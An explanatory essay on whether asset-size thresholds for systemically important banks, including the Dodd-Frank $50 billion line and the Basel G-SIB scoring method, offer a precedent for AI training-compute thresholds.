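# Asset-size thresholds for systemically important banks as a precedent for AI compute thresholds

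## What a regulatory threshold does, and the terms needed from banking and AI

A regulatory threshold is a level of some measurable quantity above which stricter rules apply. Bank regulators often use the value of a bank's assets. In 2010, after the financial crisis, the United States Congress set one such threshold at $50 billion. Since 2023, governments have set similar thresholds for artificial intelligence based on training compute, the amount of arithmetic used to build an AI model. In both fields, officials wanted stricter rules for the few actors that could cause very large harm, but they could not measure that harm in advance, so they used a quantity they could measure.

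*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which a group of experts wrote at the governor's request, defines a threshold as a "simple decision rule" that compares a quantity with a set value and brings more scrutiny to whatever exceeds it. Such rules are common. US labor law frees many businesses with under $500,000 in yearly revenue from record-keeping duties, and the European Union puts extra obligations on online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users there. Revenue is closely related to what lawmakers care about in the first case, which is whether a firm can afford the paperwork. Total assets and training compute are less direct measures of what regulators care about. Each is a size proxy, an easily measured quantity that stands in for a risk that is hard to measure.

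A regulatory threshold is only a rough measure of risk. If the threshold is $50 billion, a bank with $50.1 billion in assets is hardly more dangerous than one with $49.9 billion, yet only the larger one is subject to the rules. Being below the threshold also doesn't mean that a bank or model has been found safe. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) makes this point about the EU's AI Act, arguing that lawmakers may have good practical reasons to limit the heaviest duties to some models even though others can also produce systemic risk.

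### Bank size, and the damage a failure does

Large American banks usually belong to a bank holding company, which the Bank Holding Company Act of 1956 defines, essentially, as a company that controls a bank. The holding company can also own securities dealers, insurers and asset managers, and the stricter US rules generally apply to the whole group. Each of the six largest groups had more than 1,000 subsidiaries in 2012, according to *Bank Systemic Risk Regulation* (Labonte and Perkins 2017), a study for the Congressional Research Service, the US Congress's in-house research body.

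The US size thresholds use total consolidated assets, the book value of everything the group owns, including subsidiaries. A bank's assets are mainly loans and securities. A loan counts as an asset because the borrower owes the bank money, while a deposit is a debt the bank owes its customer. In mid-2017, the groups above the $50 billion threshold ranged from CIT, with almost exactly that amount, to JPMorgan Chase, with $2.56 trillion.

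A bank's total assets don't include credit it has promised but nobody has drawn yet, or securities it holds in safekeeping for clients who still own them. The omitted amounts can be large. The economist Simon Johnson told Congress in 2015 that nine banks had between $50 billion and $100 billion in assets in 2014, and that six of them would have passed $100 billion with their off-balance-sheet exposures included.

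People call a bank "too big to fail" when its disorderly collapse would do so much damage that the government would feel compelled to prevent it. The expectation of a rescue creates what economists call moral hazard. Creditors have less reason to watch what the bank does with their money, so the bank can take larger risks and still borrow cheaply.

The underlying property is systemic importance, meaning how much damage a firm's failure would do to the rest of the financial system. Size contributes to it. A bank with large debts inflicts large losses on its lenders when it defaults. A large bank that runs short of cash may have to sell assets quickly, which lowers the price of similar assets at other banks. But Labonte and Perkins report that many economists consider "too big to fail" a misnomer because the problem is firms that are too complex or too interdependent to fail. Larger firms tend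 to be more complex and interdependent, but not always.

Systemic importance is about damage and leaves aside how likely the firm is to fail. In 2015 the Federal Reserve, in *Calibrating the GSIB Surcharge*, put the relation in one line:

expected loss = probability of failure × damage if the firm fails

Suppose one bank's collapse would do twice the damage of another's. If both are equally likely to fail, the first imposes twice the expected loss on everyone else. A regulator can equalize the expected losses by making the first bank hold enough extra capital to halve its chance of failing. Capital is the owners' money, which absorbs losses before creditors lose anything.

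More capital lowers the probability that a bank fails, whereas a plan for winding it up in an orderly way lowers the damage if it does. A regulator who confuses the two may choose the wrong tool. The distinction also determines which banks belong under the stricter rules. A bank belongs there if its collapse would be ruinous, however cautious and well run it is, so a reckless small bank may be left out. The Basel Committee, the international body of bank supervisors that drafts common standards, applies this principle when it identifies global systemically important banks, or G-SIBs. Under *Global systemically important banks*, a chapter of its rulebook, each large bank gets a score for the impact of its failure, and a score above 130 normally makes it a G-SIB. Supervisors who want to override a score may argue only from impact, not from how risky the bank looks.

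### Training compute

An AI model consists largely of numbers called parameters. During training, the developer's computers repeatedly adjust these parameters while processing a large body of data. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in that process, usually measured in FLOP (floating-point operations, a common form of computer arithmetic). FLOP measures a total, like the distance a car has driven, whereas FLOP per second measures a chip's speed.

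*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) illustrates the scale with the Nvidia A100, a chip common in AI training at the start of the decade. An A100 can perform 312 trillion operations a second, or about 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP in a week. A training run of 10²⁵ FLOP would therefore need about 53,000 of these chips running for a week, and in practice more, because chips rarely sustain their top speed. At 2024 prices, the computing for a final training run cost about $7 million at the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP and about $70 million at the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold in a US executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025.

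Measuring training compute involves choosing what to include, as measuring bank assets does. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, the large initial run, and not the later fine-tuning that shapes a model for use. When they wrote, fine-tuning usually added only about 1 percent to the compute. A recital of the EU's AI Act includes both.

Regulators count the arithmetic used in training because a developer can estimate it before training starts, when there is still time to impose precautions, whereas a test of what the model can do has to wait until the model exists. Companies that rent out computing power could in principle check the figure without seeing the model, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found that the EU, the US and the UK had all relied on developers' own figures, with no independent technical means of verifying them. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey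 of threshold rules, found that all of them count training and none counts inference, the computing a model uses each time it answers.

More compute tends to lower a model's prediction error, lower error tends to bring greater capability, and greater capability tends to bring greater risk, both because people can misuse the model for worse ends and because more people come to depend on it. These correlations are imperfect, so Heim and Koessler, who defend compute thresholds, still call compute a "very crude proxy for risk". They would use it only as a first filter, to decide which models deserve a closer look. In bank regulation, size is meant to indicate how much damage a failure would do, whereas an AI model's capability affects both how likely an accident or attack is and how bad it would be.

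### Four ways a size proxy goes wrong

- It catches harmless actors. Zions Bancorporation had $60 billion in assets at the end of 2015, which put it under the stricter US rules, but its score for systemic importance was 3, against the cutoff of 130.
- It misses dangerous ones. State Street held $238 billion in mid-2017 and would have slipped under a line at $250 billion, although its latest score, 148, made it a G-SIB. Its importance comes largely from safekeeping other institutions' securities, which total assets do not count.
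- It invites avoidance. A bank with $9.9 billion in assets that would do best at $10.1 billion may stay where it is if new rules begin at $10 billion.
- It drifts as the world changes. Prices and bank balance sheets tend to grow, so a line fixed in dollars takes in more banks over time even if none of them has become more important.

The score in the Zions example measures a bank's importance to the world's financial system, while the US rules were about the American one. Labonte and Perkins used the score anyway, reasoning that a bank with a very low global score is arguably not systemically important at home either. That seems fair for a score of 3 but would be less convincing for a score of 50.

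Lowering a threshold catches more harmless actors, and raising it misses more dangerous ones. Only a measure that tracks risk more closely can reduce both errors. Wrongly including a harmless firm costs it little if firms above the threshold only have to file a report, but a lot if they face years of stress tests and extra capital requirements.

Firms try to stay below a threshold because of the cliff effect, a jump in obligations when a firm barely crosses the line. The usual sign of avoidance is bunching, an unusually large number of firms just below the line. Labonte and Perkins (2021), in *Over the Line*, counted banks near the main US asset thresholds below $50 billion at the end of 2020. They found 160 within 5 percent below a threshold and 128 within 5 percent above one. The gap suggests avoidance, but some of it would exist without any rules because small banks outnumber large ones.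 A firm can also reduce its reported figure only for the reporting date, which is known as window dressing. Compute may be harder to game in these ways. A developer who trains with less compute generally gets a weaker model, and Heim and Koessler argue that this also lowers the risk.

Drift is harder to correct for compute than for dollars because there are reasons to move the line in both directions. Algorithmic efficiency, the capability a developer gets from a given amount of compute, keeps improving, so models below a fixed line become more capable every year, which is a reason to lower it. But Heim and Koessler cite a doubling of computing power per dollar about every two years, which lets smaller developers afford to cross the same line and is a reason to raise it. In banking, inflation makes a fixed dollar line stricter in real terms, and the obvious remedy is to index the line to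 prices or the size of the economy so that it rises automatically.

### Three designs

Regulators have three basic ways to decide which firms come under stricter rules. The simplest is a fixed size line, which anyone can check and the regulator can apply without analysis. A firm can also tell in advance whether growing will bring it under the stricter rules. In *Over the Line*, Labonte and Perkins add that a fixed line has an advantage over a rule with several complicated criteria, because such a rule may give firms several ways to avoid it. However, the fixed line is also the design most exposed to all four failures.

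A regulator can keep an automatic cutoff but apply it to a score built from many indicators instead of a single number. The Basel Committee's version uses 13 indicators in five equally weighted categories: size, cross-border activity, links to other financial firms, complexity, and how hard it would be for someone else to take over the bank's services. For each indicator, the committee calculates a bank's share of the total across a sample of the world's largest banks and states it in basis points, or hundredths of one percent, so a 3 percent share counts as 300. The weighted average is the bank's score. Because the score is based on shares, inflation that raises every bank's figures by the same proportion doesn't change it. A bank can still manage its figures to stay below the cutoff. The indicators also measure systemic importance only indirectly, and the Basel Committee described them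 as "proxies" when it introduced the method in 2011.

The third design is designation, in which an authority weighs several factors to decide whether a particular firm is systemically important. In the United States, the Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC), a body of financial regulators, can designate financial companies that are not banks by a two-thirds vote that must include the Treasury Secretary. Designation has no numerical threshold that firms can stay just below or that can go out of date. However, it takes time and staff, and a firm can challenge the decision in court. The authority must also decide without proof because, as Labonte and Perkins observe, nobody can show that a firm is systemically important until it is in distress.

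Real systems combine the three. Supervisors can use their judgment to add a bank to the G-SIB list when its score is below the cutoff. The EU's AI Act sets a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP and also lets the regulator consider other criteria, such as a model's number of users.

Some writers already want AI regulators to borrow wholesale from banking. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) applies six mechanisms from Basel III, the international package of bank rules that followed the 2008 financial crisis, to AI developers. It argues for moving thresholds over fixed ones, partly because developers would find them harder to game. Whether such borrowing makes sense depends on when and how far bank regulators moved from fixed size thresholds towards scores and designation. It also depends on whether their experience gives lawmakers a reason to do the same with compute, given that a compute rule counts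 the arithmetic used to train a single model rather than, as in a bank rule, everything a firm owns.

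## 2010 to 2017: the $50 billion line in the Dodd-Frank Act

Congress set the $50 billion line in the Dodd-Frank Act of July 2010, the main American law passed in response to the financial crisis. Section 165 required the Federal Reserve (the Fed) to set enhanced prudential standards, meaning stricter safety rules, for every bank holding company with total consolidated assets of $50 billion or more. Section 115 allowed FSOC to recommend what those standards should contain and how they should differ between firms. The rules applied once a holding company reached $50 billion, and no official had to find that the particular bank was dangerous.

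### Where the number came from

The recorded reason for the $50 billion threshold has more to do with dividing work between regulators than with the damage a bank's collapse would do, though critics often call the figure arbitrary.

In early 2010 the Senate was considering a bill that would have left the Fed supervising only the bank holding companies with at least $50 billion in assets. The rest, which were the majority, would have moved to the agencies that already supervised the banks inside them, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency. The Senate Banking Committee's report on the bill, *The Restoring American Financial Stability Act of 2010* (2010), cited data from the end of 2009 showing that in almost every group below $50 billion, the bank itself held the vast majority of the assets. A separate supervisor for the holding company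 would therefore have had little else to look at. The committee knew that the line also took in groups that were not dangerous, and wrote that those left with the Fed would "include, but not be limited to" the ones whose failure might threaten financial stability.

According to Mondaq's *Section 165 Revisited* (2014), an article from the magazine of The Clearing House, an association of large banks, the full Senate then adopted an amendment that gave the Fed back its authority over all holding companies. The $50 billion figure no longer separated one supervisor's banks from another's, but it stayed in Section 165. The banks behind the article wanted the line changed, and they inferred from the drafts that Section 165 took its number from the supervision clause. Their inference is consistent with what the committee wrote.

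A low threshold also had a political use. If investors took a list of strictly regulated banks for a list of banks the government would rescue, the law would make moral hazard worse. Including some harmless banks could help prevent that. The Senate Banking Committee therefore wanted standards that started at $50 billion and tightened gradually, so that they wouldn't identify any one bank as systemically significant. Daniel Tarullo, then a Fed governor, similarly said in a 2011 speech cited by Labonte and Perkins that $50 billion was far below the size at which anyone would consider a bank too big to fail.

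Dodd's first draft, from November 2009, had no dollar threshold. A new agency would have designated individual firms, including banks, after weighing their debts, off-balance-sheet exposures and links to other large firms. Dodd dropped the draft because it lacked support, and by March 2010 he had replaced it with the bill that contained the threshold.

### The duties, and how far the Fed could vary them

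The best-known duty is the stress test. Each year the Fed projects how much a banking group would lose in a hypothetical crisis and whether it would still have enough capital afterwards. The 2017 scenario was a severe global recession with trouble in corporate loans and commercial property. The group also submits a capital plan that includes the dividends it hopes to pay. Under the rules at the time, if the Fed rejected the plan, the group could not pay shareholders anything until the Fed approved a new one. Labonte and Perkins call this a de facto additional capital requirement.

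A living will, or resolution plan, explains how a group could go through bankruptcy quickly without government support and without spreading the damage. Some ran to tens of thousands of pages. Regulators found all eleven plans in the first wave inadequate, and in 2016 Wells Fargo became the first bank they sanctioned over its plan. If a group's plan remained inadequate, the law let regulators raise its capital requirements, limit its growth and, eventually, force it to sell parts of its business.

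Liquidity rules address the risk that a solvent bank runs out of cash. From 2015, American banking groups above the $50 billion line had to run their own liquidity stress tests every month, and most also had to hold enough easily sold assets to cover 30 days of net withdrawals in a crisis. Management rules required publicly traded banks with at least $10 billion in assets to have a risk committee on the board, and groups above $50 billion to have a chief risk officer as well.

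Congress capped a group's exposure to any single outside company at 25 percent of the group's capital, so that one firm's failure would not bring down another. The Fed proposed rules for this in 2011 and 2016 but had not issued a final rule by the end of 2017. The Fed also had an emergency power to limit a group's debts to 15 times its equity, but only if FSOC found that the group posed a grave threat to financial stability. FSOC had never made such a finding about a bank.

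Section 165, which appears in the U.S. Code (2017) as *Enhanced supervision and prudential standards for nonbank financial companies*, allowed the Fed to vary the standards for individual banks or categories of banks according to their riskiness, complexity, activities and size. It also directed the Fed to avoid, as far as possible, "sharp, discontinuous changes" in the standards when a firm's characteristics changed only slightly. The Fed could move the $50 billion threshold only if FSOC recommended it, and only for some standards, chiefly living wills, reports on credit exposures and the 25 percent cap. The threshold was fixed for capital, liquidity, Fed-run stress tests and risk management, so the Fed could make those rules lighter for a bank with $51 billion but could not exempt it from them.

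Regulators did ease the rules for smaller groups above the $50 billion line. Groups under $100 billion that mainly took deposits could file shorter living wills, and most groups under $250 billion faced a weaker version of the 30-day liquidity rule. In 2017 the Fed also stopped judging the quality of capital planning at simpler groups below $250 billion. But most of these adjustments used more asset thresholds, which the Mondaq article criticized because Congress had asked for standards based on risk.

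Even after these adjustments, the rules could be a heavier burden, relative to size, for banks just above the line. A living will or a stress-testing department costs much the same whether a bank has $60 billion or $600 billion in assets. Harris Simmons, who ran Zions Bancorporation, joked to Congress in 2015 that his bank was "the itty-bitty SIFI" (systemically important financial institution). The ABA Banking Journal (2018), the magazine of the American Bankers Association, repeated his figures of hundreds of millions of dollars for software and outside services and nearly 500 extra full-time staff. Simmons was arguing for relief, and some of that spending would probably have made sense for a bank of that size anyway.

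### Who was above the line

Better Markets' *Everything You Need To Know About the $50 Billion Threshold* (2016), a fact sheet from a group that campaigns for tighter financial regulation, counted 36 banks above the line in November 2016, out of about 6,500. For June 2017, Labonte and Perkins list 38 groups, of which 26 were American and 12 were the US arms of foreign banks. Sorted by size, they look like this:

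| Total assets | Groups | Combined assets | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over $1,800 billion | 4 | $8,614 billion | JPMorgan Chase ($2,563 billion), Citigroup ($1,864 billion) |
| $800 to $1,000 billion | 2 | $1,748 billion | Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley |
| $250 to $500 billion | 6 | $2,199 billion | U.S. Bancorp, PNC, Capital One |
| $100 to $250 billion | 21 | $3,330 billion | State Street, KeyCorp, Huntington |
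| $50 to $100 billion | 5 | $368 billion | Discover, Comerica, Zions, CIT ($50 billion) |

JPMorgan Chase was about 51 times the size of CIT. The five smallest groups together held slightly less than PNC did alone.

Labonte and Perkins looked for a natural break in bank sizes and found one only near the top, between the six largest banks and the rest. Below that, sizes decline gradually, including around $50 billion. A $100 billion line would have fallen between Huntington at $101 billion and Discover at $94 billion, and several banks sat close to $150 billion on either side. There was a gap between State Street at $238 billion and HSBC's US arm at $308 billion, which is where Congress put the new line in 2018. But State Street is a G-SIB, so the gap in size did not reflect a difference in systemic importance.

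Size also did not separate traditional lenders from Wall Street firms, as critics of the line hoped a higher threshold would. Among banking groups above $50 billion, loans ranged from 6 to 73 percent of assets, and deposits from 0 to 91 percent of liabilities. No group under $100 billion was far from traditional banking on both measures, but some were further from it than a few of the largest groups.

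The number of banks covered also depended on which assets regulators counted. For foreign banks with US operations, the living-will rule counted worldwide assets, and about 130 banks, foreign and domestic, had to file when it took effect. Most other requirements counted only a foreign bank's US assets, excluding those of its branches, so they applied to far fewer banks.

### Holding companies only, and the "Hotel California" clause

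Section 165 covered bank holding companies, so a bank without a holding company was exempt at any size. Labonte and Perkins found one such bank above $50 billion in 2017. They also found six thrift holding companies above the line. Thrift holding companies own savings institutions rather than ordinary banks, and most of the six were insurers or investment firms. The Fed had applied almost none of the enhanced standards to them, although AIG, Lehman Brothers and Washington Mutual had all been thrift holding companies when they got into trouble in 2008. Charles Schwab, also a thrift holding company, was not under the rules, although at the end of 2015 it had a slightly higher score for systemic importance than Capital One, which was. Schwab had $184 billion in assets at the time, and Capital One had $334 billion.

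A rule that depends on legal form gives firms a reason to change their form. Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley became bank holding companies during the 2008 crisis, and Congress worried that they would give up their banks once it ended. American Banker's *FSOC will grant banks hearing process for shedding 'systemic' label* names the two firms as the reason for Section 117 of the Act. People call the section the "Hotel California" clause, after the Eagles song about a hotel whose guests can never leave.

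The clause, *Treatment of certain companies that cease to be bank holding companies* (2011) in the U.S. Code, covers any company that was a bank holding company with at least $50 billion in assets on January 1, 2010 and that received capital from TARP, the government's bank rescue program. If such a company stops being a bank holding company, it remains under Fed supervision as though FSOC had designated it. The company can appeal, but FSOC can release it only by the same kind of two-thirds vote required for a designation.

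Zions ended up testing the clause when it moved in 2017 to merge its holding company into its bank. American Banker's *FSOC removes Zions' systemic risk label* reports that its main aim was to lose its systemic status. Zions was keeping its bank and giving up its holding company, the reverse of what Congress had feared Goldman Sachs would do, but the clause still applied and Zions had to appeal. FSOC granted the appeal in September 2018, according to the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Readout of Financial Stability Oversight Council Meeting* (2018). A bank of the same size that had never taken TARP money could have shed its systemic status without an appeal.

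### The case for a size line, and the case against

Supporters of the size line valued its low cost and transparency. In a later edition of its fact sheet *Everything You Need To Know About the $50 Billion Threshold* (2018), Better Markets contrasted the line with the "complicated, multi-factor and largely political process" that some in Congress wanted instead. The line also left less to litigate, because it covered a bank above $50 billion without any judgment that the bank was systemically important. FSOC had made such a judgment about the insurer MetLife, which persuaded a federal court to overturn it in 2016.

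Labonte and Perkins add that strict rules can be useful even at banks whose failure wouldn't destabilize the financial system. The government lost money on rescue investments in some mid-sized firms, including Ally and CIT, and a regional lender's collapse can cut off credit to the areas it serves.

Opponents first objected to how the line treated the banks nearest it. The banking lawyer Satish Kini (2015) told the House that no evidence suggested a bank suddenly becomes systemically important between $49 billion and $51 billion. He also objected that the threshold stayed fixed as the economy grew. At a U.S. Senate hearing in 2014, a senator said that three regional banks in Ohio were above the line and that, as far as he could tell, none would threaten the financial system if it failed. In 2017, Keith Noreika, then the acting Comptroller of the Currency, argued that the jump in compliance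 costs discouraged mid-sized banks from growing and so protected the largest banks from competition.

Kini's comparison applies to every cutoff, including one based on a score, so it supports phasing duties in gradually more than it supports abandoning size as the test. The Ohio example is harder to answer because it concerns banks far from the $50 billion line. If the rules covered banks that posed no systemic risk, those banks paid the costs of compliance without giving the public the rules' main benefit.

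Another objection applies wherever the threshold is set. Some economists think systemic risk comes from particular activities, such as funding long-term loans with money that lenders can withdraw overnight, rather than from large firms as such. If they are right, strict rules for large banks may simply move those activities to firms the rules don't cover.

By November 2016, Barney Frank, one of the law's two namesakes, had turned against the $50 billion line. "That was a mistake," he said in a radio interview that month, which the ABA Banking Journal reported in *Dodd-Frank Author* (2016). "We should have made it much higher." He suggested $125 billion and regretted that Congress had not indexed the line to inflation. Frank still supported strict rules for the largest banks, but he objected to including regional banks, which he considered very important for lending and jobs.

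### The options before Congress in 2017

The simplest proposals were to raise the threshold. Tarullo had suggested $100 billion in 2014, and Gary Cohn, President Trump's economic adviser, reportedly favored at least $200 billion. An idea from the Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank, would have raised it to as much as $250 billion, according to American Banker's *Regulators could act unilaterally to raise systemic threshold*. On the June 2017 figures, a $100 billion threshold would have released five of the 38 groups, Frank's $125 billion would have released seven, $200 billion would have released 22, and $250 billion would have released 26. Most of the practical difference between the proposals therefore lay between $125 billion and $200 billion, and there was no obvious cutoff in the data within that range.

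Congress could also have kept an automatic rule but replaced assets with a score like the one regulators already used for G-SIBs, perhaps with a lower cutoff to suit the domestic system. Labonte and Perkins thought Congress would probably leave the details of such a formula to the Fed or FSOC.

SF Magazine's *Will SIFI oversight threshold be eliminated* reported that in December 2016 the House voted 254 to 161 to replace the threshold with case-by-case designation by FSOC under set guidelines. The Senate did not pass the bill. Designation could in principle have limited the rules to dangerous banks, but FSOC had designated only four nonbank companies since 2010, and only one of those designations remained at the end of 2017. A short official list of systemically important banks would also have sent investors the signal that the drafters of 2010 had tried to avoid.

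The Financial CHOICE Act, H.R. 10, would have let a bank choose to leave the enhanced regime and many other rules if its capital was at least 10 percent of its assets, without adjusting for the riskiness of those assets. The extra capital would have made the bank less likely to fail, but the bank would also have been exempt from the living-will requirement, which is meant to limit the damage if a bank does fail. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which estimates the cost of bills, expected about five banks with more than $50 billion in assets to choose this option, and none of the eight American G-SIBs.

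Two other bills combined an automatic rule with judgment. One of them, H.R. 3312, would have covered G-SIBs automatically and let the Fed designate other banks that could threaten financial stability. The CBO estimated that the bill would add $53 million to federal spending over ten years, because slightly more banks would fail. Simmons said the rules had cost Zions alone more than that, but the CBO counted only the effect on the federal budget, not the wider harm from a bank failure.

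The Senate's bill, S. 2155, raised the asset threshold for the full regime from $50 billion to $250 billion, but kept G-SIBs under that regime whatever their size. Banks between $100 billion and $250 billion would still face the Fed's stress tests, and the Fed could apply other standards to them where it saw a risk to financial stability or to the bank itself. Banks between $50 billion and $100 billion would only have to keep a risk committee. Congress passed the bill in May 2018.

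## 2011 to 2026: scoring the largest banks on many indicators

The first list of G-SIBs, the banks that Congress kept under the full regime in 2018, came out in November 2011, the year after the Dodd-Frank Act became law. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which brings together the financial authorities of the large economies, chose the banks using a method developed by the Basel Committee. It has updated the list every November since.

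The FSB's *2025 list of global systemically important banks* (2025) also sets out the consequences of being on the list. A bank must hold extra capital and enough "total loss-absorbing capacity", which is capital plus debt that authorities can write off or turn into shares if the bank fails. Its supervisors in different countries plan together for its failure and regularly review whether the plan would work. They also expect more of its risk management and data.

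### How the Basel Committee builds the score

Each of the five categories in the score stands for a reason why a bank's failure might do wide damage, and the Basel Committee measures all but one of them with several indicators:

| Category | Indicators (weight in the total score) | Why the category matters |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Total exposures (20%) | Other banks cannot quickly replace what a very large bank does |
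| Cross-border activity | Claims outside the home country, liabilities outside it (10% each) | Damage reaches more countries, whose authorities must coordinate |
| Interconnectedness | Claims on other financial firms, debts to them, securities issued (6.67% each) | Distress spreads through contracts |
| Substitutability | Assets in custody, payments (6.67% each); underwriting, trading volume (3.33% each) | Customers lose services that few other firms offer |
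| Complexity | Over-the-counter derivatives, Level 3 assets, trading and available-for-sale securities (6.67% each) | A complicated bank takes more time and money to wind up |

Custody is the safekeeping of securities for clients. Underwriting means helping companies and governments sell new shares and bonds. Over-the-counter derivatives are contracts, such as interest-rate swaps, that two parties negotiate directly instead of trading on an exchange. Level 3 assets trade so rarely that the bank must estimate their value with its own models.

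Even the size indicator differs from the one in US law. It measures total exposures, which add undrawn credit lines and a fuller count of derivatives to a bank's assets. This can change the ranking. At the end of 2015, Wells Fargo was larger than Citigroup by assets but smaller by exposures.

The calculation has three steps:

indicator score = 10,000 × the bank's amount ÷ the total for all banks in the sample

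category score = the average of the indicator scores in that category

total score = the average of the five category scores, rounded to a whole number

Within the substitutability category, underwriting and trading volume each get half the weight of either of the other two indicators. The sample consists of the world's 75 largest banks by total exposures, any other bank that was a G-SIB the year before, and banks that national supervisors choose to add. Before any adjustment, a bank that made up the whole sample would score 10,000 in every category, so a score of 130 means that a bank accounts for 1.3 percent of the sample's total, averaged across the categories.

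The equal weights look like a convention, since nobody has shown that cross-border activity adds exactly as much to the harm from a bank's failure as complexity does. The Committee argues only that the method covers many sides of systemic importance, is fairly simple, and is more robust than the available statistical models or a method with only a few indicators.

### State Street's score at the end of 2015

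State Street's score is far from what its size alone would suggest. *Size Alone is Not Sufficient to Identify Systemically Important Banks* (2017), published by the US Treasury's Office of Financial Research, lists the indicator scores of large American banks and of foreign banks' US holding companies. The scores use the original method, which had twelve indicators (trading volume was added later) and gave the three substitutability indicators equal weight.

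| Category | State Street's indicator scores | Average | Points in the total score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 32 | 32 | 6.4 |
| Interconnectedness | 34, 174, 63 | 90.3 | 18.1 |
| Substitutability | 320, 1,521, 0 | 613.7, capped at 500 | 100 |
| Complexity | 21, 123, 39 | 61 | 12.2 |
| Cross-border activity | 42, 75 | 58.5 | 11.7 |
| Total | | | 148.4 |

State Street's published score of 148 was 18 points above the cutoff. Its custody figure of 1,521 means that it looked after about 15 percent of all securities in custody across the world sample, or roughly €19.5 trillion. Its own exposures were only about €230 billion. Size accounted for about 6 of its 148 points and substitutability for 100.

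Capital One was larger than State Street, with a size score of 47 against 32, but its total score was only 20. It held almost no assets in custody for others and did very little business abroad, so the categories that raised State Street's total added almost nothing to Capital One's. BB&T, a regional lender, was closer to State Street in size, with a score of 30, and its total was 14. If the indicators are even roughly right, two banks of almost the same size can differ tenfold in the damage their failure would do.

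Nobody can check a G-SIB's score against the losses its collapse would cause, because no score comes with an independent estimate of those losses. The State Street example shows that size and the indicators can give different results. The case for believing the indicators rests on how a failure would cause harm, since thousands of funds and pension plans would have trouble reaching their securities if a major custodian stopped working.

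### The cap on substitutability

Without the cap on the substitutability score, State Street would have scored about 171. The Basel Committee introduced the cap after finding in 2013 that substitutability affected the scores of banks that dominate payments, underwriting or custody more than intended. A few firms do most of the world's custody business, so their shares of it are far higher than any bank's share of total exposures. At the end of 2015, Bank of New York Mellon, State Street and JPMorgan Chase together held 46 percent of the assets in custody across the sample. JPMorgan, the highest-scoring American bank, accounted for 3.9 percent of total exposures.

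The substitutability score is capped at 500, so it can add at most 100 points to a bank's total, which is below the cutoff for a G-SIB. No bank can therefore become a G-SIB through substitutability alone, even if it has a monopoly on a service that markets need. This is odd because the method is meant to identify banks that can't be replaced.

The Office of Financial Research criticized the cap on similar grounds. JPMorgan had announced in 2016 that it would stop settling trades in US government securities, which would leave Bank of New York Mellon as the only firm providing the service. The office argued that Bank of New York Mellon's score should rise as a result. But the bank's substitutability average was already above the cap, at about 833 in 2015, so a larger share of the service would have added nothing to its total. The office cited a 1985 operational failure that left the Bank of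 New York unable to pass on securities it had received for others, after which the Federal Reserve had to lend it $23 billion. The office would have preferred indicators of how concentrated a service is, such as a bank's share of clearing and settlement.

Removing the cap would have had less effect on capital requirements than on scores. Recalculated from the end-2015 figures, JPMorgan's score would have risen from 464 to 582, enough to raise its requirement under the Basel method. Bank of New York Mellon's would have risen from 160 to 227, three points short of the next level, and State Street would have stayed at the lowest level for a G-SIB.

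In 2017 the Committee proposed dropping the cap and considered adding an indicator for short-term borrowing. The revision it published in July 2018 kept the cap and did not add the borrowing indicator. It added trading volume as the thirteenth indicator, halved the weight of underwriting to make room, and included banks' insurance subsidiaries in six of the indicators. The Committee said it would look for a better way to measure substitutability at its next review so that it could remove the cap. The FSB first applied the revised method to data from the end of 2021. The cap was still in the rules in August 2026.

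### The cutoff, the buckets and supervisors' judgment

Above the cutoff, the Committee sorts banks into buckets 100 points wide, and each bucket carries its own capital requirement. The requirement is a percentage of risk-weighted assets, a total in which a risky loan counts for more than a safe government bond. The Basel Committee's *Global systemically important banks (G-SIB)*, a page of data behind the scores, gives the boundaries and the requirements. The table sets them beside the list that the FSB released on November 25, 2026:

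| Score | Extra capital | Banks on the 2026 list |
|---|---|---|
| 530 to 629 | 3.5% | None |
| 430 to 529 | 2.5% | JPMorgan Chase |
| 330 to 429 | 2.0% | Bank of America, BNP Paribas, Citigroup, HSBC, Industrial and Commercial Bank of China |
| 230 to 329 | 1.5% | 7 banks, among them Goldman Sachs, Barclays and UBS |
| 130 to 229 | 1.0% | 16 banks, among them Wells Fargo, Morgan Stanley and Bank of New York Mellon |

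The buckets replace one large jump in capital requirements with several smaller ones. A bank with $1 trillion in risk-weighted assets needs $10 billion more capital when it reaches 130 points, and another $5 billion when it reaches 230. The jump into the top bucket, which is empty, is twice as large as the ones just below it. If a bank outgrows the existing buckets, the Committee will add more, each with a higher requirement, so that a bank that keeps growing more important will keep facing higher requirements.

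The cutoff of 130 is open to the same complaint as the $50 billion threshold. Two Federal Reserve researchers, Passmore and von Hafften, concluded in 2017 that it "can misclassify" banks and suggested 52 instead, according to the Office of Financial Research. Although 52 is less than half of 130, the change would have added only one of the American banks in the office's figures, Northern Trust, another custodian, which scored 56. Few American banks scored between 50 and 150, whereas asset sizes ran almost continuously across the $50 billion line.

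Supervisors can overrule the calculation, but the Basel Committee made that difficult and expects it to be rare. They must support an adjustment with documented evidence, which can include supplementary indicators or facts that no indicator records, such as a major restructuring. They may not lower a bank's score because its home country has good plans for handling a failure. A bank's home supervisor needs a stronger case to lower the requirement than to raise it, and the reverse is true for foreign supervisors. The Committee explains this difference by saying that it sets minimum standards. The difference also seems a sensible guard against national favoritism, since a home supervisor may want to spare its own bank and a foreign one may want to burden a competitor.

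The Committee publishes the world totals, the cutoffs and the banks' indicators so that a bank can work out how a change in its business would alter its score. A bank near a cutoff can also use them to calculate exactly how much business it must shed to score below it. Because most of the indicators are year-end amounts, the bank can try to shrink just for that date.

### What moves a bank up or down

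The 2026 list has the same 29 banks as the lists of 2024 and 2025. Yicai Global's *FSB Keeps China's Five Large State-Owned Banks in Same Buckets* (2026) reports that BNP Paribas moved to a higher bucket, Mitsubishi UFJ Financial Group moved to a lower one, and the other banks stayed where they were. The Chinese financial news outlet 第一财经 names the banks in the third bucket in *2026全球系统重要性银行名单公布* (2026) and adds that size has affected the scores less in recent years. Complexity contributed most to the changes in both 2025 and 2026. A bank can thus move up because it holds more derivatives or hard-to-value assets, even if its balance sheet has hardly grown.

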